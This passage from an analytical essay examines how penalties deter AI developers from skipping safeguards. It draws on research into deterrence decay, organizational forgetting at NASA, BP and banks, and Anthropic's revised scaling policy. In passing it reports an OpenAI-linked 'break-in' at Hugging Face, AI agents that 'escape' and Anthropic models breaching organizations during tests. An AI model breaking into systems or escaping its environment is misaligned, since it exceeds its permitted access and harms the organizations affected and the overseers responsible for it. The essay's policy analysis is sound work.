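Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. That was an asking price, which reflects hopes for the whole business. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time of the break-in, so researchers cannot isolate the market's reaction to it as Armour and colleagues did in their study. All these reports came before California sued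 in November.

### Staff, insurers and business partners

Employees may punish a developer more effectively than customers do, because they can see whether it skips safeguards without waiting for a failure. In the repeated game, this raises x. If staff noticed every time, and enough of them left to cost the developer more than $500 million, skipping safeguards would no longer pay. But staff who own shares lose money if the company's value falls, and those most troubled by its conduct may leave first. The people who remain may mind less, much as Tirole's firm with a bad reputation struggles to sustain good work.

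Liability insurance pays for harm to third parties, so insurers have a direct reason to care about that harm. An insurer that could inspect the developer in the running example would charge more if the safeguard were missing, and the developer would pay the extra cost every year. But a judgment-proof developer has less reason to buy insurance, and insurers have few past failures on which to base their prices.

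Business partners may have more leverage than ordinary customers. A cloud provider or a large corporate client can ask for evidence of safeguards before signing a contract, and can include a right to suspend the service. It will use that right only if suspension would harm it less than carrying on. A partner that has invested in the developer or built its products around one model may have nearly as much to lose as the developer.

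Leaving a developer is useful only if there is a safer one to go to. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic over the Hugging Face break-in could not be confident of reducing the risk. If every developer seems equally unsafe, customers have little reason to switch, and the developer responsible for a failure keeps its market share.

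A serious failure does less damage to a developer's reputation when outsiders cannot tell the developer apart from its rivals. Two companies may both have had AI agents escape, yet differ greatly in how quickly they noticed and what they changed afterwards. A developer that proved its safeguards were better would gain customers, and its rivals would then risk losing theirs. When serious failures are rare, a clean record cannot prove this, so customers would need evidence of the safeguards themselves.

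## How deterrence fades after a penalty

Violations usually fall after a penalty and then gradually rise again. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman named both parts of this pattern in a 1990 review of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence, punishment or threats of arrest aimed at one offence or place. Residual deterrence is the reduction in violations that lasts after the penalty or crackdown ends. Deterrence decay is the return of violations toward their earlier level when no new penalty follows. The speed of decay matters most when penalties are rare, because a developer may have decades to become less careful before the next one.

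### What outlasts a crackdown

Sherman reviewed 18 crackdowns, and 15 reduced offending at first. In most of the long ones, the effect soon began to shrink, sometimes while the police were still adding officers or punishments. He attributed this to offenders overestimating the risk when a crackdown begins and gradually discovering their mistake. In five cases with data from afterwards, offending stayed down well after the crackdown ended, and in two of those it stayed down longer than the crackdown had lasted.

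A later randomized experiment was less encouraging. In 2009 the Philadelphia police sent 240 new officers to patrol 60 violent areas on foot, and violent crime fell by 23% relative to similar areas without patrols. In *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013) found no remaining deterrent effect in any of the patrolled areas after the experiment ended, even though some commanders kept a few officers on foot. Where the patrols lasted 22 weeks, the effect was already fading before they ended.

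Sherman recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from place to place, so that police gain some residual deterrence in each. This works only while people overestimate the risk of being caught. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that a crackdown can also work when people know the true risk. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens would never offend, the other 50 offend unless they are certain to be caught, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police choose at random, everyone faces a 50% risk and all 50 potential offenders offend. If half of the potential offenders and half of the other citizens have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 potential offenders without brown eyes offend.

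Suppose a regulator can audit one of five AI developers each year, and each developer skips its safeguard unless the chance of an audit is above 50%. If the regulator chooses at random, each developer faces a 20% chance, which deters none of them. If the regulator announces which developer it will audit, that developer will use its safeguard, but the other four have no reason to. The audited developer also has no reason to continue once it knows the auditors have moved on.

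### A regulator that firms cannot see

Dilmé and Garrett explain residual deterrence with a model in which offenders again make no systematic mistakes. A long-lived regulator faces a new firm in each period. The firm decides whether to offend at the same time as the regulator decides whether to inspect. A firm that offends keeps its gain, which varies from firm to firm, if it is not inspected, and pays a penalty larger than that gain if it is. The regulator pays i to inspect and values a conviction at y.

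Economists call this an inspection game, and neither side can afford to be predictable. If the regulator always inspected, no firm would offend and the inspections would be a waste. If it never inspected, every firm would offend. In equilibrium, firms offend just often enough to leave the regulator indifferent between inspecting and waiting, so the probability of an offence is

i / y

Dilmé and Garrett then add a cost of starting to inspect, written here as C, which the regulator pays whenever it inspects after a period of inactivity. It may have to hire specialists, study an industry or buy equipment. The FTC, for example, had to set up a forensics laboratory when it began pursuing large companies over privacy in the late 2000s. If firms know that the regulator was idle in the last period, the probability of an offence in a single encounter rises to

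(i + C) / y

because the regulator needs a better chance of a conviction to make starting worthwhile. With y = 100, i = 5 and C = 15, firms offend 5% of the time against a regulator that was already inspecting and 20% of the time against one that was idle.

When the game repeats and firms can see only past convictions, these costs produce a cycle:

1. At first, offending is at its baseline. An idle regulator sometimes starts inspecting, just often enough to keep the firms' estimate of the risk constant.
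2. A conviction reveals that the regulator was inspecting and so has already paid the start-up cost. Firms conclude that it is probably still inspecting, and offending falls.
3. The regulator may quietly stop straight after the conviction. It may also carry on, even though few firms are offending, because stopping would mean paying the start-up cost again later.
4. Each period without a conviction makes it a little more likely that the regulator has stopped. Offending rises until it reaches the baseline, unless another conviction restarts the process.

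After a penalty, firms' belief that the regulator is inspecting fades slowly, because even an active regulator convicts few firms when few offend. Suppose firms think there is a 60% chance that the regulator is inspecting (odds of 1.5 to 1), and 5% of firms offend. Each period without a conviction then cuts the odds by 5%. If offending stayed at 5%, ten such periods would lower the perceived chance to 47%.

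The baseline itself is lower than the single encounter suggests. A regulator that starts inspecting gets a chance of a conviction now and can continue later without paying C again. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the baseline probability of an offence is

(i + (1 − δ) × C) / (y − δ × C) = 6.5 / 86.5 = 7.5%

If C is zero, the formula gives 5%, the same as in the single encounter, and the cycle disappears. A regulator that can start inspecting at no cost has no reason to keep inspecting through a quiet spell. Firms therefore can't infer from a conviction whether the regulator will inspect next time, and they offend as often as before.

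A higher start-up cost for new cases makes residual deterrence last longer but also raises baseline offending. Dilmé and Garrett show that when inspections are frequent enough, the net result is that firms offend more on average. A long lull after a penalty may therefore mean that firms know the regulator's start-up cost is high, rather than that the regulator is good.

Recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent events, is a simpler explanation for the lull. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study which found that British army executions in the First World War modestly reduced desertion by English soldiers, although the soldiers had no apparent rational reason to respond. They think their own model fits a six-month police crackdown in Georgetown, Washington, better. Arrests and fines rose sharply there, so the higher risk was real. Residents still believed the risk was high at least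 a month after the crackdown ended, which was a reasonable mistake because they could not easily tell that the police had stopped.

An authority that investigates AI developers probably faces high start-up costs, since it needs people who can reconstruct what hundreds of agents did. Once California has built that expertise for its case against OpenAI, a second case should cost less. Other developers then have reason to be careful while they believe California still has the team.

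The model assumes, however, that an inspecting regulator can convict any firm that offends. Suppose instead that the regulator can convict only after a serious failure, which follows just 1% of offences. In the numerical example, an inspection would still cost 5 but would bring an expected reward of at most 1, so the regulator would never inspect, no matter how many firms offended.

### When the regulator wants deterrence, not convictions

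Dilmé and Garrett mainly study a regulator that values convictions for their own sake. They think this is realistic for many agencies, and note that an annual ranking of competition authorities focuses on successful prosecutions. They also study a regulator that cares only about reducing offences.

In a single encounter, this second regulator never inspects, because the firm chooses at the same time and an inspection would cost money without preventing anything. Every firm therefore offends. In the repeated game, a sufficiently patient regulator may inspect because a conviction would reduce offending for several periods. That reduction replaces the direct reward as the reason to inspect, and the same cycle can appear.

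But there is another equilibrium, with no deterrence. If firms ignore convictions, a conviction brings no lull in violations, so the regulator has no reason to seek convictions. It never inspects, so firms are right to ignore it. Two authorities with the same powers and penalties could therefore get opposite results because firms expect different things of them.

When a regulator values convictions, the level of offending does not depend on expectations in this way. Rewarding officials for successful cases may therefore make deterrence more dependable, though it can also lead to abuse. Dilmé and Garrett cite the police in Ferguson, Missouri, who concentrated on writing tickets to raise revenue. An elected attorney general who gains politically from winning a well-known case resembles the conviction-seeking regulator more than the one that only wants safe AI.

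### How much deterrence a rare penalty sustains

A simple formula can illustrate how much the rate of decay matters, though it does not come from the research. Suppose penalties arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Each one raises deterrence to the same peak, however recent the last penalty was. The effect then decays at a constant rate κ, so a fraction e^(−κt) of the peak remains t years after the latest penalty.

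At a randomly chosen moment, the probability density of the time since the last penalty is λe^(−λt). The average effect, as a share of the peak, is therefore

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) × e^(−κt) dt = λ / (λ + κ)

If the effect of a penalty halves every two years, κ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35. With one penalty a year, deterrence then averages 1 / 1.35, or about 74% of its peak. With one penalty every 20 years, it averages 0.05 / 0.40, or about 13%.

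| Average time between penalties | Effect halves every year | Every 2 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 74% | 94% |
| 5 years | 22% | 37% | 74% |
| 20 years | 7% | 13% | 42% |
| 40 years | 3% | 7% | 27% |

The last row matches the running example when all five developers skip the safeguard.

The 13% average also includes long periods with almost no deterrence. With one penalty in 20 years and a two-year half-life, deterrence would be below a tenth of its peak about 72% of the time. A larger fine could raise the peak, but even a fine that stopped every violation at first would prevent only 13% of violations on average.

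The result depends only on the ratio of the penalty rate λ to the decay rate κ, so doubling the half-life of the effect helps as much as doubling the frequency of penalties. Either change would raise the result from 13% to 22%. If penalties follow only serious failures, making them more frequent may require more failures, but making their effect last longer does not.

### How long real penalties have worked

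A two-year half-life may be too long. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills that reported their water pollution every month. When a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation at mills across the state fell by about 64% over the following year. In the second year the reduction was about 27%, and the underlying estimate was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the effect halves in about ten months. One penalty in 20 years would then keep average deterrence at between 5% and 6% of its peak.

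Regulators imposed only 24 fines against 423 violations, and the fines were small, averaging $48,000. Other mills in the state responded to a fine almost as strongly as the fined mill did, which suggests that fines worked mainly by showing that the regulator was willing to act. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill over the next year, but its estimated effect in the second year was only a sixth as large and not statistically significant.

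The result probably owes little to regulators fining mills after a bad spell that was about to end anyway. Shimshack and Ward found that unusual spells lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

Publicity about workplace safety had a more lasting effect. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standardized its policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above an unannounced cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) compared neighbours of workplaces whose penalties fell just above the cutoff with neighbours of those just below it. The two groups should have differed only in that the first was more likely to read about a violation in the local news.

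OSHA applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 km found 0.45 fewer violations on average. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives an estimate of about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a 73% reduction. The improvement appeared within six months and was still there after three years, when the study period ended. Serious accidents also fell. Johnson (2020), in the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

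Deterrence can also weaken over decades while enforcement continues. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, found that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 19% in 1979–1985, 11% in 1987–1991, and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–1998. They could not fully explain the decline, which appeared in nearly every kind of plant they examined. Because plants were still receiving new penalties, this decline differs from the fading of a single penalty's effect, but it suggests that new penalties may not restore deterrence to its earlier peak.

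Tax audits have some of the longest measured effects. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used more than 53,000 tax returns from a British programme that chose people for audit at random. An audit raised reported tax for five years. Only people whose returns contained errors responded, and the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income.

### Why some effects last longer

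The studies differ in method and in how long they followed people, but the contrast between the settings is large.

| Setting | Initial effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Foot patrols in Philadelphia | 23% less violent crime | No detectable effect after the patrols ended |
| Fines on paper mills | 64% lower chance of a violation across the state | 27% in the second year, not statistically significant |
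| Speeding tickets near Prague | 70% lower chance of another ticket | At least two years |
| Press releases about workplace safety | 73% fewer violations nearby | At least three years |
| Random tax audits in Britain | Higher reported tax | Five years |

Part of the difference is whether people can see enforcement stop. Anyone on a street corner in Philadelphia could tell when the officers had left. Near Prague the cameras kept running, and drivers could not have told if the authorities had lost interest. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a conviction continues to deter firms when they can see only convictions, but it has no further effect when they can see whether the regulator inspected in the last period. Firms in the model also offend more when the regulator discloses all its activity, provided inspections are frequent enough.

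Visibility cannot fully explain the difference, because the mills could not see their regulator lose interest either. Penalties also differ in whether they change something lasting. Shimshack and Ward attribute violations at the mills to production levels, maintenance and attention, which managers can change from month to month. But a factory that installs a guardrail after reading about a neighbour's fine is unlikely to remove it. Advani and colleagues think the effects of tax audits last because the audits give the authority information. Once it knows what someone earns from a stable source, a much lower figure the next year looks suspicious. This also explains why people with correct returns did not react.

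Some effects last because somebody other than the regulator keeps up the pressure. Johnson found that press releases improved safety where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Employers also did not focus on the kinds of violation the press releases described, which they might have done if they were only trying to guess what OSHA would check next. He concludes that employers were mainly trying to avoid trouble with their workers, who stay on the site after the inspector leaves. His study does not show what would happen if OSHA stopped issuing press releases, because employers kept seeing new ones throughout.

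AI safeguards can be lasting or easily reversed. An isolated test environment is like the guardrail, since a company that has built one may keep using it out of habit. Testing each model thoroughly before release is more like maintenance at a paper mill, because the company pays for it every year and can save money by doing less. The safeguard in the running example is also easily reversed, since skipping it saves $500 million a year.

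All these studies concern violations far more common than AI catastrophes. In an average month, more than 2% of the mills were in violation, and a typical OSHA inspection found about two violations. No study has measured how much deterrence remains 20 years after a penalty. The percentages from the decay formula are only as accurate as the half-life used to calculate them.

Deterrence could even fade more slowly when failures are rare. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, firms relax as time passes without a conviction, because an active regulator would probably have convicted somebody by then. In the running example, even a decade without a failure is weak evidence, so a developer that reasoned only from its own record would barely relax. But the experiments on learning show that people often relax much faster than that, and those who remember the penalty eventually leave.

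A developer may also have good reason to discount an old penalty. Shimshack and Ward argue that mills give more weight to recent fines because they suspect the regulator's approach may be changing. AI law is changing faster than water pollution law was in the 1990s. By 2036, California may have a different attorney general, and Congress may have overridden the state's laws. Even a developer that remembered the OpenAI case perfectly could therefore reasonably doubt that the state would bring another.

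## What organizations forget when staff leave

If a developer paid a $100 billion penalty in 2030 and skipped the same safeguard again in 2040, most people would say it had forgotten its lesson. They could mean any of three things:

- Nobody left at the company understands how the failure happened or what the safeguard was for. This loss of knowledge makes the company underestimate f, the chance of failure that skipping adds.
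- Staff still understand the danger but no longer expect to pay for it. This loss of fear lowers their estimate of q or S.
- Managers remember both the failure and the penalty, and decide that the rule is no longer worth its cost. This is deliberate relaxation.

When an organization loses both its knowledge of the risk and its fear of the penalty, the effects multiply. Suppose the developer comes to believe that skipping precautions adds 0.5% a year to the chance of failure instead of 1%, and that a quarter of failures draw a penalty instead of half. Its estimate of the expected penalty falls from $500 million a year to $125 million.

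Staff turnover can cause either loss, but it cannot by itself explain deliberate relaxation, which a company can choose while everyone who saw the penalty still works there.

### How quickly the witnesses leave

Suppose a share d of the staff leaves each year, the company replaces them, and its headcount also grows at a rate g. After t years, the share of staff who were there for the penalty is

((1 − d) / (1 + g))^t

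If 20% of staff leave each year and headcount stays constant, 11% of the staff remember the penalty firsthand after ten years. If headcount instead grows by 50% a year with the same turnover, the share falls to 15% after three years.

| Years since the penalty | No growth | 20% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 51% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 4% |
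| 10 | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |

The bottom right figure is theoretical, since ten years of 50% growth would make the company 58 times as large. But AI developers have grown even faster over shorter periods. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there, which put him in the top 30% by length of service. Even if nobody had left, only about a third of the staff could have remembered a penalty from the year before.

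These companies seem to lose somewhat less than 20% of their staff a year. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that 67% of OpenAI's recruits and 80% of Anthropic's were still there after two years, equivalent to losing about 18% and 11% a year. Long-serving staff usually leave less often than recent recruits, so employees who were there when a penalty was imposed may stay longer than they would at a constant departure rate.

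The people who decide whether to skip a safeguard matter more than the average employee. Suppose ten people make the decision, and each has a 20% chance of leaving every year. There is a 68% chance that at least one of them is still there ten years after a penalty, and one may be enough to remind the group if the others listen. After 20 years the chance is 11%.

If only the people who saw a penalty feared it, the decay formula for rare penalties would apply directly. When 20% of staff leave each year, the number of witnesses halves about every three years. With one penalty every 20 years on average and no growth, deterrence would average 18% of its peak.

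Authorities lose staff too. California limits its attorney general to two four-year terms, so an attorney general who brings a case will normally have left office ten years later. Losing investigators may matter more. If the people who worked out what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 took jobs in industry, California would have to incur much of Dilmé and Garrett's start-up cost again, and the developers that had hired them would know that it had lost their expertise.

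### How banks forget bad loans

Banks are a useful comparison because the dangers of their decisions also show up years later. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, propose that a bank's lending standards loosen as time passes since its last wave of bad loans. Some loan officers who saw those losses leave or are promoted, and the bank hires others to handle growing demand. The officers who stay get out of practice at spotting trouble. When loans next go bad, they relearn how to spot it, and standards tighten again.

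Berger and Udell tested this on American banks from 1980 to 2000, with more than 200,000 observations of loan growth. They dated each bank's last bust to the year, among the current one and the previous ten, when its reserves for loan losses were largest relative to its loans. In a typical estimate, business lending grew 0.53 percentage points faster for each further year since the bust. After five years that comes to 2.65 points, against average growth of 6.52%. The pattern held for banks of every size, and when Berger and Udell controlled for anything that affected all banks in the same year, such as a recession.

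The evidence from interest rates is less consistent. The smallest banks reduced the premium they charged borrowers by about 0.05 points a year, or a quarter of a point after five years. Large banks barely changed theirs, and their senior managers did not report easing standards. Berger and Udell suggest those managers either did not intend the easing or were trying to offset it, for instance by charging more for whole classes of loan.

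The study measures time since the last bust, not how many loan officers remembered it, so it can't separate the effects of turnover, rusty skills and ordinary complacency. Faster lending is also only indirect evidence of lower standards, although the researchers controlled for the bank's health and for demand.

Berger and Udell's explanation also applies to the people who are supposed to catch mistakes. A bank's internal reviewers judge loan officers largely by which of their loans go bad, so in good years they have little evidence to judge them by. Shareholders and regulators have the same difficulty. After ten years without a serious failure, a safety reviewer at an AI developer would have a similar problem, and so would the regulator checking the reviewer's work.

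Some of this decline in lending standards may be deliberate. Limiting how much loan officers may lend would drive away good customers and make a bank's profits look worse than its rivals', so managers may prefer to let standards slip and wait for the next bust to show which officers are good. A bank can survive this because most bad loans are small, but an AI developer might not survive waiting for a catastrophe to show which of its managers are careless.

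### Forgetting without departures

Organizations can lose knowledge even if their staff stay. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built nearly identical cargo ships during the Second World War. The yards became more productive with experience, but the benefit faded quickly. They estimated that a yard that stopped building would have kept only about 3% of its accumulated know-how after a year, and turnover did not explain the loss. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) re-examined the same shipbuilding programme and found much slower forgetting, so the 3% figure is probably too low.

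Organizations seem to retain what they learn from failure longer than what they learn from success. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit improved more after failures than after successes, and that the knowledge they gained from failures faded more slowly. But a launch organization soon flies again and finds out whether its engineers fixed the fault, while an AI developer that restores a missing safeguard can't tell whether it works from another year without a serious failure.

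The damage from turnover also depends on how an organization is structured. Carley's *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* simulates organizations that face a series of similar problems, each too complex for any one person, and whose members rely on their own past experience. In the simulations, teams generally learn faster and better than hierarchies, but hierarchies suffer less from high turnover, particularly when the problem can't be split into separate parts. Part of an organization's memory lies in who advises whom, so a departure can disrupt those relationships as well as take away one person's experience.

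If the same holds at an AI developer, a close-knit safety team could be the best at learning from a failure but also be harmed the most when members leave. Carley's simulated staff at least get a steady supply of similar problems to learn from, which serious AI failures do not provide.

### Swings between safety and innovation

A serious error can temporarily shift a company's priorities even if the company learns little that is new. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler theorize that an error pushes an organization towards safety and away from goals such as efficiency. As this effect weakens, the other goals regain priority and another error follows.

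*On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016) describes a study of 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of them had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, but this extra caution later declined.

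The researchers suggest that organizations forget because of turnover, reorganization, new leadership and pressure from investors. In *Never Again…*, an article for supply chain managers, Polidoro says the most common cause is complacency. He argues that long periods without a serious error create a false sense of security, and the company goes back to cutting costs. If he is right, a developer could keep all its staff and still become less careful about safety.

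A company that becomes less cautious some time after withdrawing a drug has not necessarily forgotten the failure. It has good reason to check its other drugs right after the withdrawal, and less reason once it has checked them. Patent applications, drug tests and articles cannot show whether the company returned to a sensible level of caution or fell below it. Polidoro argues that companies cannot focus equally on safety and their other goals, and told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample contradicted this. Even so, a company could maintain a minimum level of safety without giving safety as much attention as its other goals.

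Slow penalties might make the swings worse. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, which simulates the same cycle, finds that a delay in responding to one error significantly affects how well the organization learns in later cycles.

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a booster joint whose rubber seals had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and the night before the launch some of them argued against it. The next 87 shuttle flights succeeded, but in February 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam from its fuel tank had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. Each accident killed seven people.

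The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. Before each accident, managers had seen a fault many times without disaster and had come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of Challenger. *How institutions decay* (Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek, 2024) describes it as a gradual shift in what people considered an acceptable risk.

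NASA's design rules for the shuttle did not allow debris to hit it, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Because the shuttles kept returning, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

NASA seems never to have applied the general lesson of Challenger to foam, so this may not be a case of forgetting. A piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank in 1983, before Challenger, and NASA kept accepting such losses while it reformed its safety procedures after 1986. It did remember the specific lesson, because it redesigned the booster joint, which never caused another accident.

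The shuttle programme's purchasing power had fallen by roughly 40% in a decade, and NASA was pressing to meet a launch date for a section of the International Space Station. These pressures encouraged managers to treat foam loss as routine, but they do not explain why managers already did so in the 1980s.

Poor communication mattered most once Columbia was in orbit. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing, and managers did not pursue the requests. Communication had failed in a similar way before the Challenger launch in 1986, when engineers' objections did not reach the officials who made the final decision. Forgetting is most plausible here, because NASA strengthened its safety organization after Challenger and then let it weaken as budgets fell. The three explanations are therefore hard to separate, but turnover alone accounts for little of the failure.

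NASA also faced no fine comparable to a company's, so its experience says more about keeping knowledge than about keeping fear.

### BP between Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. OSHA fined the company $21 million, and BP later pleaded guilty to a crime under the Clean Air Act and paid another $50 million. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The blowout killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

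BP clearly still remembered Texas City five years later, which is a short time for a company to forget an accident through staff turnover. If 20% of the staff left each year, about a third of those employed at the time of the accident would still have been there. The chief executive had changed, but the new one, Tony Hayward, took over in 2007 with a public promise to concentrate on safety.

BP remembered the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery mainly as a refinery problem. The independent panel it set up under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined its five American refineries. Offshore drilling belonged to a different part of the company, with different managers and engineers. Much of the lesson may never have reached them, in which case BP failed to pass it on rather than forgot it.

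The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) reported that Transocean, the rig's owner, had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea four months before the one on the Deepwater Horizon. Transocean had prepared a presentation on what went wrong, but the Deepwater Horizon crew never received it.

Cost pressure could help explain both accidents. The US Chemical Safety Board linked the Texas City explosion partly to spending cuts at the refinery. The well in the Gulf was about six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, and the Commission found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had saved time and money.

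BP may never have been very afraid of another penalty. Its two fines for Texas City came to $71 million, little more than a day's profit at its 2005 rate, and the more than $1 billion it set aside for victims was still a small part of one year's profit. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in fines, partly because BP had not fixed hazards at the refinery as it had agreed to. If BP had not finished repairs even at the site of the explosion, forgetting was probably not the main problem.

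The fines for Texas City gave BP's managers no reason to expect that Deepwater Horizon would eventually cost the company more than $60 billion. A company can learn from a modest first penalty that penalties are real but affordable. An AI developer that paid $200,000 over the July 2026 break-in might draw both conclusions.

### When departures help

Turnover can also remove people who have grown used to a danger. NASA staff who had watched shuttles return safely with foam damage had weak evidence that foam was harmless. An engineer from outside might have asked why NASA was ignoring its own design rule.

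March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated the effect of turnover on an organization's knowledge. When conditions kept changing and nobody left, the organization's members came to share the same beliefs and its knowledge went out of date. Moderate turnover helped because newcomers did not yet share those beliefs. AI changes quickly enough for this to apply, since a safeguard that suited the models of 2026 may be useless against later ones.

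But newcomers may not challenge existing practices. Herzog and colleagues argue that people follow the behavior of their coworkers. If experienced staff ignore a rule, recruits will probably learn to ignore it too. The practice can then continue after everyone who started it has left, as cheating does in Tirole's model of collective reputation.

Newcomers may also behave worse than the people they replace. Herzog and colleagues describe a model by the economist Avner Greif in which newcomers join a system that runs on trust, have no reputation to lose and exploit what others built. The benefit of turnover therefore depends on whether the people who leave accepted bad practice or objected to it, and on how much the newcomers can change.

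The decline can be hard to see from outside. In Herzog and colleagues' account, people lose some of their motivation to follow a rule before their compliance falls, and the written rule may never change.

### A pledge that Anthropic remembered

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that the company said this implied a temporary pause in training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic openly dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

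Loss of knowledge cannot explain the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Fading fear of an earlier penalty cannot explain it either, because Anthropic adopted the pledge voluntarily, not in response to a penalty.

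Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. A RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as not currently possible.

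Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this had not yet happened. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires regular public risk reports and a published list of nonbinding safety goals.

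Karnofsky stresses the old policy's side effects. He thought that meeting its highest security standards in time would probably have meant pausing for years, and that this prospect put pressure on the company's own risk assessments. A developer that must stop if it finds a danger has a reason not to find one, much as liability can discourage it from investigating.

Critics answered that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz welcomes the company's honesty and accepts that keeping an unworkable promise might have been wrong. He still thinks Anthropic should face consequences for breaking it, because the reversal makes future promises harder to trust, including those between rival developers.

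Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, take a more favourable view. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, and that the revision did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they acknowledge that the pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

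One way to judge a change like this is to ask which of the reasons were new. Anthropic learned from using the policy that its thresholds were ambiguous and could distort its assessments, and correcting a rule on that basis is not forgetting. The problem of reckless competitors, however, was already familiar, since METR's original 2023 proposal discussed it and suggested an exception. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new either. On that point, Anthropic seems to have faced a sacrifice it had foreseen and decided not to make it.

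In Becker's condition, b, the saving from dropping the pledge, had grown. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The saving included everything Anthropic might lose by falling behind, and the only penalty was damage to its reputation.

A company can change its safety policy much faster than its staff turn over. Anthropic lists three more versions of its policy in the roughly three months between version 3.0 and 26 May 2026. In that time, a company that loses 20% of its staff a year would lose about 5% of the people who remembered the old rule.

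## Penalizing frequent conduct instead of the rare disaster

A food inspector can fine a restaurant for a warm refrigerator before anyone falls ill. Several proposals for AI would similarly penalize conduct that happens often enough for people to observe and remember, instead of waiting for a disaster.

Suppose an inspector checks the developer in the running example once a year and notices a missing safeguard half the time. Skipping the safeguard then pays only if

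$500 million > 0.5 × fine

so a fine just over $1 billion is enough, compared with $100 billion for a penalty that follows a serious failure. The fine can be a hundredth of the size because the developer is a hundred times as likely to pay it.

A fine of this size avoids most of the problems with the larger penalty. A developer with $50 billion can afford it, and most of the executives who skipped the safeguard will still be there when the developer is fined. The EU's 3% limit already allows such a fine for developers with turnover above $33 billion. Even if skipping the safeguard brought a $20.5 billion advantage in a race, the fine needed to offset it would be $41 billion rather than $4.1 trillion.

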